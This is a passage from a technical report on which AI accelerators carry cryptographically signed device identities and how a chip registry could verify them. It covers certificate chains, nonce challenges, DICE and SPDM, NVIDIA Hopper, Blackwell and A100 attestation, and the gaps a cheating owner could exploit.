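# Which deployed AI accelerators carry signed device identities and which do not

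## What a signed device identity is and how to tell whether a chip has one

AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Many are graphics processors (GPUs), and others are designed specifically for this work. A registry of accelerators lists each chip's maker, model, owner, and perhaps location. An export-control office, an inspectorate under a future treaty, or a cloud company tracking its own hardware might keep one. Each time a machine reports in, the registry's keeper needs to know whether the chip responding is the one on the list.

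A serial number cannot prove that a particular chip is present, because software reads the number off the chip and anyone who controls that software can make it report a different one. An owner who had sold a listed chip abroad could program an ordinary server with no accelerator to keep reporting that chip's number.

A signed device identity is a secret key that no other chip has, together with a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the matching public key. The chip can prove that it holds the secret key without revealing it, so copying its serial number is not enough to impersonate it. The idea is older than the AI boom. IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2009), a standard for network equipment, requires the maker to give each device a globally unique identifier and store it in a way that protects it from modification. For industrial equipment, OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*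 requires every device to have a private key and a certificate as proof of its origin.

### Keys, certificates, chains and revocation

Public-key signatures use a matched pair of very large numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key puts it and a message into a formula that produces a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key, or work out the private key from the public one.

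A public key is only a number, so a verifier who receives one over a network cannot tell from the key alone whose it is. A certificate links the key to its holder. It is a small file that contains the public key and a description of the holder, and it is signed by an issuer. For a chip, the issuer is the maker. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computer hardware, published the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022), which recommends including one line with the manufacturer, product and serial number, such as ACME:WIDGET:0123456789. The format is fixed, so a program can copy the line straight into a database. The maker's signature then covers the serial number. The field is optional, though, so a registry cannot count on finding it.

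Makers generally issue chip certificates through a certificate chain, in which each key signs the certificate below it. The chain starts with a root certificate, which the maker signs with the root's own key. One or more intermediate certificates follow, often one per product family, and the chain ends with the individual chip's device certificate. This lets the maker keep the root's private key, its most valuable key, offline. If someone steals an intermediate key, the maker can revoke that branch without affecting the others. A verifier only needs to obtain the root certificate beforehand and decide to trust it.

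Cancelling a certificate is called revocation. The maker either publishes a list of cancelled certificates or runs a service that reports the status of one certificate at a time, commonly over the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Revocation matters more for chips than for websites, whose certificates expire after a limited time. DMTF recommends that device certificates last until the end of the year 9999 because most components have no clock to check the date. If a chip's key leaks, its certificate stays valid until the maker revokes it, and a verifier that skips the revocation check will keep accepting it.

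### One challenge from start to finish

Say that the keeper of a registry, the verifier, wants to check one entry over a network connection. The exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier asks for the chip's certificate chain and receives it. This proves nothing so far, because certificates are public and anyone could have kept a copy.
2. The verifier generates a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
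3. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key from the chain.
5. The verifier works up the chain. Each certificate must refer to the one above it and carry a signature that fits the key above it, the dates and permitted uses must be in order, and the root must be one that the verifier already trusts.
6. The verifier checks with the maker that no certificate in the chain stands revoked.
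7. The verifier compares the device certificate with the one in the registry's entry.

DMTF calls step 5 alone "insufficient" because a correctly formed chain does not show that the component that returned it is its rightful owner. The signature shows this, and the nonce shows that the signature is fresh. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* defines a nonce as a number that only its generator can predict and that has a negligible chance of occurring twice. Without one, an attacker could record a single valid signature and replay it for years. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, explains that if a verifier gets its own nonce back under a valid signature, the signing must have happened after the verifier generated the nonce.

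The comparison in step 7 is needed even when the certificate chain is valid. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same brand. A maker's certificate shows that a laptop is genuine, but the company also needs something specific to the device, such as its public key, to recognize the laptop as its own. Likewise, a registry that checked only the chain would accept any genuine chip from that maker, including one that nobody has declared.

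A passed challenge shows that something with access to the private key just signed a nonce, but not where the chip is. A server in one country could forward the nonce to the real chip in another and return the signature, and the only sign in the exchange would be a short delay. A passed challenge also doesn't show that there is only one copy of the key. Birkholz and colleagues note that if a factory generates keys outside the chips and copies them in, it has to protect the key generator and the path to the chip. Keys that a chip generates itself and never releases are safer, but an attacker in the factory might still get the maker to certify the attacker's own public key.

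### Root of trust, attestation, DICE and SPDM

All of this depends on the chip's root of trust, a small piece of hardware that holds or derives the keys, supports the rest of the chip's security, and has to be taken on trust by outsiders. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. DMTF warns that if an attacker compromises the trusted code behind the protocol, the compromise is undetectable, so the chip's reports are only as trustworthy as that code.

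Attestation extends the challenge to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Along with the nonce, the chip signs measurements of its firmware, usually hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when any part of the firmware changes. The verifier compares them with the maker's reference values for good firmware. A registry needs only the identity, but the measurements help it judge how far to trust the identity, since altered firmware might misuse the key.

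Some chips do not store a finished signing key and instead compute it again at each start. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard recipe for the first stage of this, and Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets it out. The maker gives each chip a unique device secret (UDS), a value with no relation to that of any other chip. At reset the engine takes the hash of the first firmware that is about to run, the "first measured code" (FMC). It mixes the two with a one-way function to produce a compound device identifier (CDI), for instance

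CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

where H is a hash function and HMAC a hash that takes a secret key, here the UDS. The engine then blocks access to the secret, erases any traces of it from memory and hands only the CDI to the firmware, which can derive further keys from it.

If the first measured code changes, the CDI changes, and so does every key derived from it. This prevents malware from obtaining the keys of the firmware it replaced, but it also means a routine security patch could make a chip unrecognisable to a registry that lists it. A maker can avoid this by putting the first measured code in read-only memory, where it stays the same for the life of the chip. The DMTF specification also allows the device certificate to belong to a key that stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs. That key signs "alias certificates" lower in the chain, which may change with the firmware. A registry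 should record the device certificate, because if it recorded only the bottom certificate of such a chain, it could lose track of the chip at the next update.

DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises the messages in this exchange. GET_CERTIFICATE requests the certificate chain, CHALLENGE sends the nonce, and GET_MEASUREMENTS requests the firmware fingerprints. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have adopted SPDM.

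"Supports SPDM" in a product description does not prove that a chip has a signed identity. In the specification, a device's identity consists of a key pair and "optionally" a device certificate, and a simple component that reports measurements without signing them needs no certificate. The support may also belong to a different part of the machine. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several generations of network adapters and a switch chip, which sit near accelerators in a data centre. A server whose accelerators have no certificates could still return a valid certificate chain from its network card, so a verifier has to check which product the certificate describes.

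### Five steps from a serial number to a usable identity

The features that makers advertise can be put in order by how much they let an outsider establish.

| Step | What the chip has | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A serial number that software can read | Which number the software reports |
| 2 | Firmware that the chip checks before running it | Nothing about which chip it is |
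| 3 | A secret key unique to the chip | That the same key signed on two occasions, given a trusted record of the public key |
| 4 | A maker's certificate for that key | That the maker ties this key to this chip, given access to the chain |
| 5 | A public way to obtain and check the chain | All of the above, without private arrangements with the maker or owner |

A chip carries a signed device identity from step 4, and it is ready for an outside registry at step 5.

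A key without a certificate (step 3) has some use. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to use a database of public keys instead of certificates, and DMTF lets a vendor hand over a raw public key in a trusted environment. But someone has to record each key while the chip is in trustworthy hands, and it is too late to do that for a chip that left the factory years ago and has since changed owners.

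AMD's server processors illustrate step 5, although they are general-purpose CPUs and not accelerators. The IETF describes AMD's public web service for these processors on its wiki. Anyone who knows a processor's product family and hardware ID can download the certificate for that processor's key, the certificates above it and the revocation list. The wiki reproduces one such download, made with a single command on 16 April 2025. The processor certificate's validity period begins exactly 24 hours before the download, which suggests that AMD generates the certificate on request. The service has no function for listing processors, so a caller without a hardware ID cannot get a processor's certificate. Such a service would suit a registry that already holds the IDs of declared chips, but it would not help anyone find undeclared ones.

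### Why signed firmware is no identity

Secure boot, the check in step 2, does not give a chip a signed identity, although both involve a maker's signature. In secure boot, the maker signs the firmware with a private key. The chip uses the matching public key to check that the firmware is the maker's, and refuses it if the signature does not fit. Every chip of the model can hold the same public key, and none needs a secret of its own. If an outsider sends such a chip a nonce, the chip has no key of its own with which to sign it. A signed identity requires a private key inside the chip and the matching public key outside it.

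Firmware authentication does not show that a chip has a signed device identity, since NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs gained the two features years apart. According to NVIDIA, these GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware and firmware revocation, among other protections. Firmware revocation cancels old versions of the software and does not affect a chip's certificate. An on-die root of trust and attested boot arrived only with the Hopper generation and its H100, which has a private identity key in its fuses and a matching device certificate.

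### How good the evidence is

A chip's place on the scale is only as certain as the documents behind it. The best evidence is a mechanism that the maker documents and outsiders can test, such as AMD's certificate service for server CPUs. A claim by the maker alone is weaker evidence. NVIDIA's statement about firmware authentication on the V100, for example, comes with no procedure for testing it.

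Some chips have no public documentation, and for those we can report only that we found none. The maker may have fitted a key and a certificate and told only its customers, or kept both for its own use. Outsiders cannot tell such a chip from one that has neither.

The evidence for a single chip can also be mixed. A user can fetch an H100's certificate and check it against NVIDIA's root certificate, which is the best kind of evidence. But the user has to trust NVIDIA's claim that the private key exists only in that chip's fuses, because no challenge could detect a second copy of the key.

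## Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA's H100, the main product of its Hopper generation, has the best-documented signed identity of any AI accelerator. Blackwell, the next generation, has the same kind of identity. NVIDIA developed it for confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU protects a customer's data from the server's operator. Before sending patient records to a rented GPU, for example, a hospital wants evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is sound. A registry keeper can use the same evidence, but most of NVIDIA's published material describes GPUs with confidential computing switched on. The mode is off by default, and the evidence a GPU can provide without it depends on the generation.

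### The key in the fuses

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100's fuses, which are microscopic links that can be written only once. In NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) identifies it as an ECC-384 key, a 384-bit key for elliptic-curve signatures. He writes that NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing.

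If there are copies of the private key to destroy, the key must exist outside the chip for a while, so someone in the factory could steal it. The public keys that NVIDIA keeps should amount to a list of every H100 it has made, which would be a good starting point for a registry if NVIDIA were willing to share it.

Outsiders know little about the hardware around the key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces the design together from patents, talks, experiments and the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver. According to the patents, only SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, can access the identity key, and SEC2 also produces the signed reports. A 2023 NVIDIA talk attributes the reports to a different internal processor. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, but they note that users would see no difference.

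Less is publicly documented about Blackwell than about Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the successor to the 2023 white paper, describes a fused key and an on-die root of trust in both generations. It omits the earlier edition's step-by-step account of attestation and doesn't give Blackwell's key type. NVIDIA may well have kept ECC-384, but that is a guess.

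### Five certificates

Gu and colleagues found that an H100's certificate chain has five certificates. From the top, they are:

- the root certificate
- a model certificate
- a provisioner certificate, for the key with which NVIDIA certifies individual GPUs
- the device identity certificate, which is NVIDIA's name for the GPU's device certificate
- the attestation certificate, which the GPU itself signs with its fused key

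The verifier gets the first three certificates in the chain from NVIDIA's driver and the last two from the GPU. It then replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the driver could supply a completely false chain, including the root.

The GPU needs an attestation certificate because it signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives again at every full reset. Nertney describes this derivation as deterministic, so a chip that starts in the same state gets the same key. According to Gu and colleagues, the derivation uses measurements from early in the boot process, so a different starting state may produce a different key. The device identity certificate, which is the one to put in a registry, stays the same.

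A verifier can also get that certificate without querying the chip. Every H100 contains a per-device identifier (PDI), and Nertney writes that NVIDIA's Device Identity Service returns the matching certificate for a given PDI. An export-control office with a list of PDIs could, in principle, collect the certificates for a whole shipment before anyone switched the GPUs on, but each GPU would still have to sign a nonce to show that it is present. Nertney does not give the service's address or terms of access.

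### The report and its reference values

The signed report contains the verifier's nonce, 64 measurement records, and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. Each record contains the measurement type, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values for these hashes in Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed files with their own certificate chains. A check uses one manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. NVIDIA runs three online services. The RIM service distributes the manifests, the OCSP service handles revocation checks, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) runs the whole check for customers who don't want to do it locally.

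The result of a check is a set of named fields. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists them for the current version, 3.0, and these matter most to a registry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce used in the check |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the GPU's report contains the nonce that went in |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Expiry date, validity and revocation status of the GPU's certificates |
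| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the report is correct |
| `hwmodel` | The GPU model |
| `ueid` | A "Universal Entity Id" |
| `secboot` and `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |

The natural field to copy into a registry is `ueid`, but NVIDIA doesn't explain in its list of fields how it derives the number. The list has no field for the GPU's public key, device certificate or location, or for whether confidential computing mode is on. To compare certificates, a registry therefore has to keep the evidence the GPU returned as well as the result.

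### One check, from command to verdict

Take an H100 with the mode switched on, in a server whose main processor is from Intel or AMD. The operator has assigned the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator can't read it. The customer logs in to this machine and uses `nvattest`, the command-line program in the open-source attestation kit that NVIDIA publishes:

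`nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local`

Nertney's and Gu and colleagues' accounts together show what follows:

1. The software generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits.
2. It hands the nonce to NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which passes it to the driver. The driver then requests signed measurements from the GPU's system processor in an SPDM message, as a developer sets out in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum.
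3. The GPU returns its signed report, and the software collects the certificate chain.
4. The software inserts its own root certificate, checks every signature in the chain and queries the OCSP service about the certificates.
5. It checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two matching manifests, and checks their signatures and certificates too.
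7. It compares each measurement in the report with the values that the manifests allow.
8. If everything fits, it reports success. The customer then enters `sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`, which marks the GPU as ready. Until then, a GPU in this mode accepts no work.

With the `local` option, every step runs on the machine that contains the GPU. That suits a customer checking a rented GPU for themselves, but not a registry, because the machine's owner could alter the program to print a success message. A registry would have to choose the nonce itself and then either examine the raw evidence on its own computer or use NRAS.

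NRAS returns its result as a signed token, which anyone can check against the service's public keys. The signing certificate is valid for 24 hours. The token contains the nonce, so the registry can tell whether the token answers its own request. NRAS also rejects a nonce it has already received from the same device in the past 24 hours. According to Nertney, though, each server instance keeps its own record of nonces in memory, so a replay that reached another instance might be accepted. A registry should therefore compare the nonces itself.

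The verifier depends on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service checks the main processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nertney describes local checking for sites with no internet connection and warns that these sites' revocation data can go stale.

A GPU can fail the overall check even when its certificate chain, signature and nonce are all valid, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with its identity. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a forum thread from March 2025, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that NVIDIA's service had no manifest for one version of the H200's firmware. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU checks might fail because of a mismatch in the measurement record at index 9, which Google and NVIDIA were working to fix. A registry should read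 the identity fields separately from `measres`, and treat a firmware mismatch as a reason to ask questions.

### Which models have an identity

The white papers describe whole generations. The best source for individual models is the confidential computing release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published in August, because they list the firmware each model needs for that mode. Confidential computing depends on attestation, which requires a device certificate, so any model in the release notes must have a signed identity.

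| Model | Evidence of a signed identity | Signed report with the mode on | Signed report with the mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full description by Nertney | Documented | No documented route |
| H200 | Model named in release notes | Documented | No documented route |
| H800 | Model named in release notes | Documented | No documented route |
| H20 | Model named in release notes | Documented | No documented route |
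| GH200 | Hopper generation only | Not listed | No documented route |
| B200 | Model named in release notes | Documented | Documented for the generation |
| GB200 | Blackwell generation only | Not listed | Documented for the generation |
| B300 | Blackwell generation only | Not listed | Documented for the generation |
| Rubin | Support for attestation announced | Later than the release notes | Documented for the generation |

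The H800 and H20 are Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The release notes give a minimum firmware version for confidential computing mode on each, so both have certificates, like the H100. A GPU with older firmware would need an update to use the mode. A reply in *Does H800 support HCC?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, confirms that an owner can turn on the mode on an H800 with NVIDIA's administration tools. The only evidence for the H20 is one line in the release notes.

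The GH200 combines a Hopper GPU and Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based processor, in one module. The GPU presumably has a fused key like other Hopper chips. But Nertney and Mandakolathur name only Intel and AMD processors as hosts for confidential computing, and the release notes don't list the GH200. The GH200 therefore probably has a device identity that no published procedure can use.

The GB200 also uses Grace, but with Blackwell GPUs, and the B300 is a later Blackwell model. Neither appears in the August 2025 release notes, but this is weak evidence that they lack attestation support, because NVIDIA's documents lag behind its products. *GPU Claims*, for example, still describes a check that the GPU is either "AMPERE or HOPPER", although the release notes include the B200. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had only partial features of this kind. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software is better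 evidence, since it supports attestation on "Blackwell and newer GPUs" and comes in a version for Arm processors.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in 2026. In the announcement of its fleet software, NVIDIA lists attestation as available on Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Rubin GPUs with a new processor called Vera. The GPU's measurements in that system are signed with "on-device certificates", so Rubin must have certificates. The evidence is only a product announcement, which gives no details of Rubin's key or certificate chain.

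### What a GPU can prove with the mode off

This matters more for a registry than anything else about NVIDIA's identities, because operators of large clusters have good reasons to leave confidential computing off. Nertney puts the traffic between processor and GPU at about 4 gigabytes per second with the mode on, because the processor has to encrypt all of it. According to the release notes, the mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly and which large training clusters use to link their servers. The standard mode allows one GPU per virtual machine. A variant called Protected PCIe covers eight Hopper GPUs, but only in one type of air-cooled server.

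Blackwell and Rubin GPUs can produce a signed report with confidential computing (CC) mode off. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, part of the manual for its fleet software, restricts attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs and states that the feature "applies to non-CC mode systems". The current guide to NVIDIA's attestation kit also has a separate entry for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", which requires only a supported GPU and one of two software libraries to collect the evidence. An earlier edition of the guide listed only a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine, so non-CC attestation seems to be a recent addition.

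The owner controls all the software on such a machine, including the driver, but this does not let them forge a report because the attestation key is inside the GPU. A modified driver could still forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere, as with any challenge over a network.

The documents suggest that Hopper GPUs don't support attestation with confidential computing mode off, but they don't quite settle it. The fleet software runs on Hopper GPUs "without attestation". In *GPU authenticity*, a forum thread started by a buyer with doubts about some H100 cards, the reply on how to authenticate the chip begins with setting the GPU to confidential computing mode and requires an Intel or AMD processor that supports it. NVIDIA defines the "off" setting as one in which no features specific to confidential computing are active. However, the attestation kit's guide lists only "a supported NVIDIA GPU"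 as the requirement for checks with the mode off, and doesn't name the generations.

None of these sources explains whether hardware or software prevents the GPU from signing reports when the mode is off. The fused key stays in the chip whichever setting the owner chooses, and neither white paper mentions a circuit that blocks it when the mode is off. In *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, a developer asked whether this would require modified drivers, modified firmware, or different hardware. If firmware is the only obstacle, an NVIDIA update could enable Hopper GPUs already in use to sign reports, but if the obstacle is in the hardware, those GPUs will never be able to.

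In the meantime, a registry could still check Hopper GPUs if the operator switched confidential computing mode on for the check and off again afterwards. Nertney writes that the host or the server's management controller can change the setting, which takes effect after a GPU reset. The operator would also have to start a confidential virtual machine, run `nvattest` in it, and then reverse these steps. The GPU does no other work during that time, and the server needs a suitable processor and recent enough firmware. That might be acceptable once a year or when a GPU first enters the registry, but it would be far too disruptive to do daily. No documented procedure of this kind exists for the GH200.

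Of the GPUs running today with the mode off, Blackwell and Rubin models could prove their identity once software is installed. Most Hopper models would have to change modes temporarily.

### The route through the management controller

Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor and restart the machine. It has its own network connection and runs independently of the main operating system. If the BMC could request a GPU's certificate and a signed nonce over SPDM, a registry could run its checks without installing anything on the main system or interrupting customers' work.

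NVIDIA's published material doesn't establish that a registry could use SPDM attestation to identify its GPUs. The company's SPDM attestation guide lists network adapters and a switch chip but no GPU. According to the December 2025 edition (NVIDIA, 2025), those devices support the commands a registry would need, including `GET_CERTIFICATE` and `CHALLENGE`.

Hopper GPUs use SPDM, but apparently with NVIDIA's driver rather than the BMC. Gu and colleagues found the SPDM responder in the GPU's system processor, which they say communicates only with the driver on the main system. Another processor in the GPU receives messages over MCTP, a transport protocol that management controllers also use. Gu and colleagues describe the driver using it to start the GPU's firmware, which isn't evidence of an identity check. The BMC can change the confidential computing setting, so it has some way of sending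 commands to the GPU, but none of this shows that it can get a signature back.

With the mode on, reading the device certificate over the management path looks unlikely to work. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs then restrict that path to an "anonymous" level of information about the card's health, and a device certificate identifies the card. With the mode off, it is unclear for both generations whether the certificate can be read this way.

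Gu and colleagues describe an external root of trust on some boards, a separate microcontroller made by Microchip that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts. If a management controller obtained a certificate from that part, the certificate would identify only the microcontroller, so a registry would need other proof that the microcontroller was still next to the same GPU.

### Fleet monitoring and location

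In December 2025, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, described a feature of an opt-in NVIDIA software service that could show which country a GPU was in. Wccftech obtained a statement in which NVIDIA confirmed that it had built and privately demonstrated the technology, and reported that customers could choose to install it. Both outlets connected the feature with smuggled Blackwell GPUs.

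The service is now generally available as NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, who have to request access. Customers install an agent, a small open-source program that runs on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the agent reads data but changes nothing on the server. Installing it requires administrator rights, a recent version of NVIDIA's monitoring software, and the attestation kit.

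The agent monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Rubin. On those two, the GPU signs its measurements, the agent sends them to NRAS, and NRAS passes a verdict to the customer's dashboard. NVIDIA runs this check daily or on demand. Customers can download reports that list their GPUs and each one's current result, which is close to what a registry would want. However, NVIDIA doesn't mention signing these reports, and a customer could edit an unsigned report before handing it over. The registry would do better to ask for the signed token from NRAS.

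NVIDIA's announcement of the service describes a global view of the fleet and "compute zones", which group machines that the customer enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. TechSpot also reported that the dashboard shows where GPUs are. Neither account explains whether NVIDIA measures the location or relies on the customer to report it, and the announcement doesn't mention the country-level check from the December reports. If the customer supplies the location, the dashboard provides no independent evidence of where the GPUs are.

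The software agent is optional, so an operator who has smuggled GPUs into a country can leave it uninstalled, and NVIDIA then receives no data from those machines. It is more useful to an honest owner who wants to show that its GPUs are still the ones it bought. For a registry that requires owners to prove possession, the agent shows that daily checks across a large fleet are practical without confidential computing, though a government would still have to make participation compulsory.

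### The limits that NVIDIA states

According to both editions of the white paper, confidential computing is meant to withstand software attacks, replayed messages, and basic physical attacks such as a device that taps the connection between processor and GPU. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside, which they say is excluded because it is highly impractical.

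NVIDIA wrote this list for a cloud customer facing a dishonest operator or an intruder. The exclusions matter more for a registry, because the GPU's owner is the one with a reason to cheat. An owner can keep a GPU in a laboratory indefinitely and can afford to ruin several while learning how to extract a key from one. A government has more money for this than a dishonest cloud employee. If it succeeded, it could use the key in any computer and sell the GPU, and the registry would keep receiving valid signatures until somebody noticed.

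An owner can deny service by disconnecting a GPU from the network at any time, and nothing in NVIDIA's design prevents this. The registry then shows only that no signature arrived. The GPU may have failed, be in a warehouse, or be running in another country, so the registry's operators need a rule for how long a GPU can go without sending a signature before someone inspects it in person.

Researchers have also published weaknesses in NVIDIA's confidential computing. Those that Gu and colleagues reported to the company concern the data passing between processor and GPU more than the identity key. In its 2023 white paper, which covers an early-access release, NVIDIA cautioned that the software might not yet support every claim. The general release followed in February 2024. In the legal notices of both editions, NVIDIA disclaims any warranty for the information, including the 2023 statement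 that it destroys all copies of the private key.

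## Nvidia A100s, inference cards and gaming GPUs

Below NVIDIA's largest GPUs, only the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has a documented identity that outsiders can check. It is a card for ordinary servers that handles both AI and graphics. The evidence is mixed for the A100, NVIDIA's main AI training GPU before the H100. Microsoft has described A100s with device certificates, but NVIDIA's current instructions include no way to check them. For the rest, from the V100 of 2017 to the RTX 5090 gaming card, public sources document only protected firmware.

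The steps in this table run from 1, a serial number that software reads, to 5, a certificate chain that anyone can obtain and check.

| Product | Generation | Highest step with evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 2 | NVIDIA's own statement |
| T4 | Turing | 2 | NVIDIA's statement about the generation |
| A100 | Ampere | 4 in a preview on Microsoft's cloud, otherwise 2 | Two Microsoft accounts, with no current way to test them |
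| A800, A10 | Ampere | 2 | NVIDIA's statement about the generation |
| L4, L40S | Ada Lovelace | Probably 2 | Inference from earlier generations |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace | Probably 2 | Inference from earlier generations |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | Probably 2 | Inference from earlier generations |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation and Max-Q | Blackwell | Probably 2 | Inference from earlier generations |
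| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Blackwell | 5 | Release notes, datasheet and attestation software |

### Protected firmware on the V100 and Turing

NVIDIA describes the V100's protection as AES authentication of the firmware that runs on the GPU. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same secret key both produces a value and checks it, and the key has no public half for NVIDIA to certify. Even if every V100 had its own AES key, an outsider would need that key to check the chip's response, and anyone with the key could forge a response.

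NVIDIA added protections in Turing, the generation that includes the T4 inference card, and in Ampere. These include countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock at the right moment to make it skip a security check. None of these protections lets the chip sign a registry's nonce.

### The A100 preview on Azure

In about 2022, Microsoft offered Azure cloud customers a preview of Ampere Protected Memory (APM), which let an A100 set aside part of its memory for a customer's data and block the server's operator from reading it. NVIDIA adapted the idea from a mechanism it had built to stop people from copying protected films during playback. Only the SEC2 security processor could move data out of the protected region, and it encrypted the data first.

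APM was much weaker than Hopper's confidential computing mode. APM kept the customer's data secret but not the customer's code, and it could not guarantee that nobody had altered either one.

For a registry, the identity behind APM matters more than the memory protection. According to Microsoft, NVIDIA gives the A100's hardware root of trust a unique identity and a matching certificate during manufacturing. The rest of the design Microsoft describes closely resembles Hopper's. The root of trust measures the firmware at boot, and SEC2 signs the measurements with a fresh attestation key, which the chip's unique device key endorses. NVIDIA's driver checks the signed report before setting up an encrypted channel over SPDM.

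Microsoft adds that any outside party could use these reports. Its invitation to the preview, *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, also describes attestation with "a unique GPU identity provisioned by NVIDIA during manufacturing". A chip with such an identity would be on at least step 4.

Customers had to sign up for Microsoft's preview of confidential GPU virtual machines, which had up to four A100s. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) announced its next confidential GPU service in November. That service used the H100 and AMD processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory.

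### Whether A100s have certificates

NVIDIA and Microsoft seem to give conflicting accounts of when NVIDIA's GPUs gained some of their security features. In its 2023 post on the H100, NVIDIA credits the Hopper architecture with the on-die root of trust and measured boot, and calls the H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing. Microsoft had already described a root of trust and measured boot on the A100.

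The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA counted only finished products. The reply in a November 2024 thread on NVIDIA's forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, describes APM as having SPDM but being "more of a proof-of-concept lead up to Hopper CC". A company might well leave a proof of concept out of its product history.

The A100's root of trust may instead be on the board, outside the GPU die. NVIDIA's phrase "on-die" allows for this, and Gu and colleagues describe a separate security microcontroller on some boards. But Microsoft wrote that the GPU itself includes the root of trust, so this explanation fits less well.

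The A100s in the preview very probably had device certificates, since Microsoft worked on the feature with NVIDIA and had no obvious reason to invent a factory process. It is less certain that every A100 has one. Both Microsoft accounts describe a factory process, which suggests that NVIDIA did not add keys to a few of Azure's cards afterwards. But NVIDIA could have reserved a production batch for the preview, or started the practice partway through the A100's production run.

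The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower links between GPUs, which NVIDIA made for China after the US restricted A100 exports. Neither Microsoft account mentions it. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, kept the H100's device identity, so the A800 probably matches the A100 in this respect.

### Checking an A100 today

NVIDIA publishes no working procedure for this. *Attestation*, a part of the documentation for NVIDIA's checking software, lists a "Hopper H100 (or later)" GPU as a requirement. The August 2025 release notes give firmware requirements only for Hopper and Blackwell models. According to the 2024 forum reply, attestation was "effectively just Hopper" at the time.

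One piece of NVIDIA's documentation suggests otherwise. The architecture field in NVIDIA's attestation results lists Ampere alongside Hopper in all three versions of the format, probably as a leftover from the APM preview. The field shows that NVIDIA once planned for Ampere reports, but an A100 owner would also need a driver that requests the report, firmware that signs it, and reference values to compare it with.

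NVIDIA's open-source driver also contains confidential computing code in files named after Ampere and Pascal. A developer asked about it in *Why does the Nvidia driver include confidential computing-related code*, and the reply pointed to APM. The file names are poor evidence of what a chip can do. NVIDIA says it introduced firmware authentication with the V100, which is newer than Pascal. Drivers often reuse code from an old generation on newer chips, so the confidential computing code in a Pascal file probably runs on Hopper.

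An A100 owner could settle much of this by extracting a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA's root certificate and publishing it with a signature over a fresh nonce. Until someone does that or NVIDIA clarifies, a registry should treat A100s as having no usable certificate and enrol them some other way, such as by inspection.

### The A10, L4 and L40S

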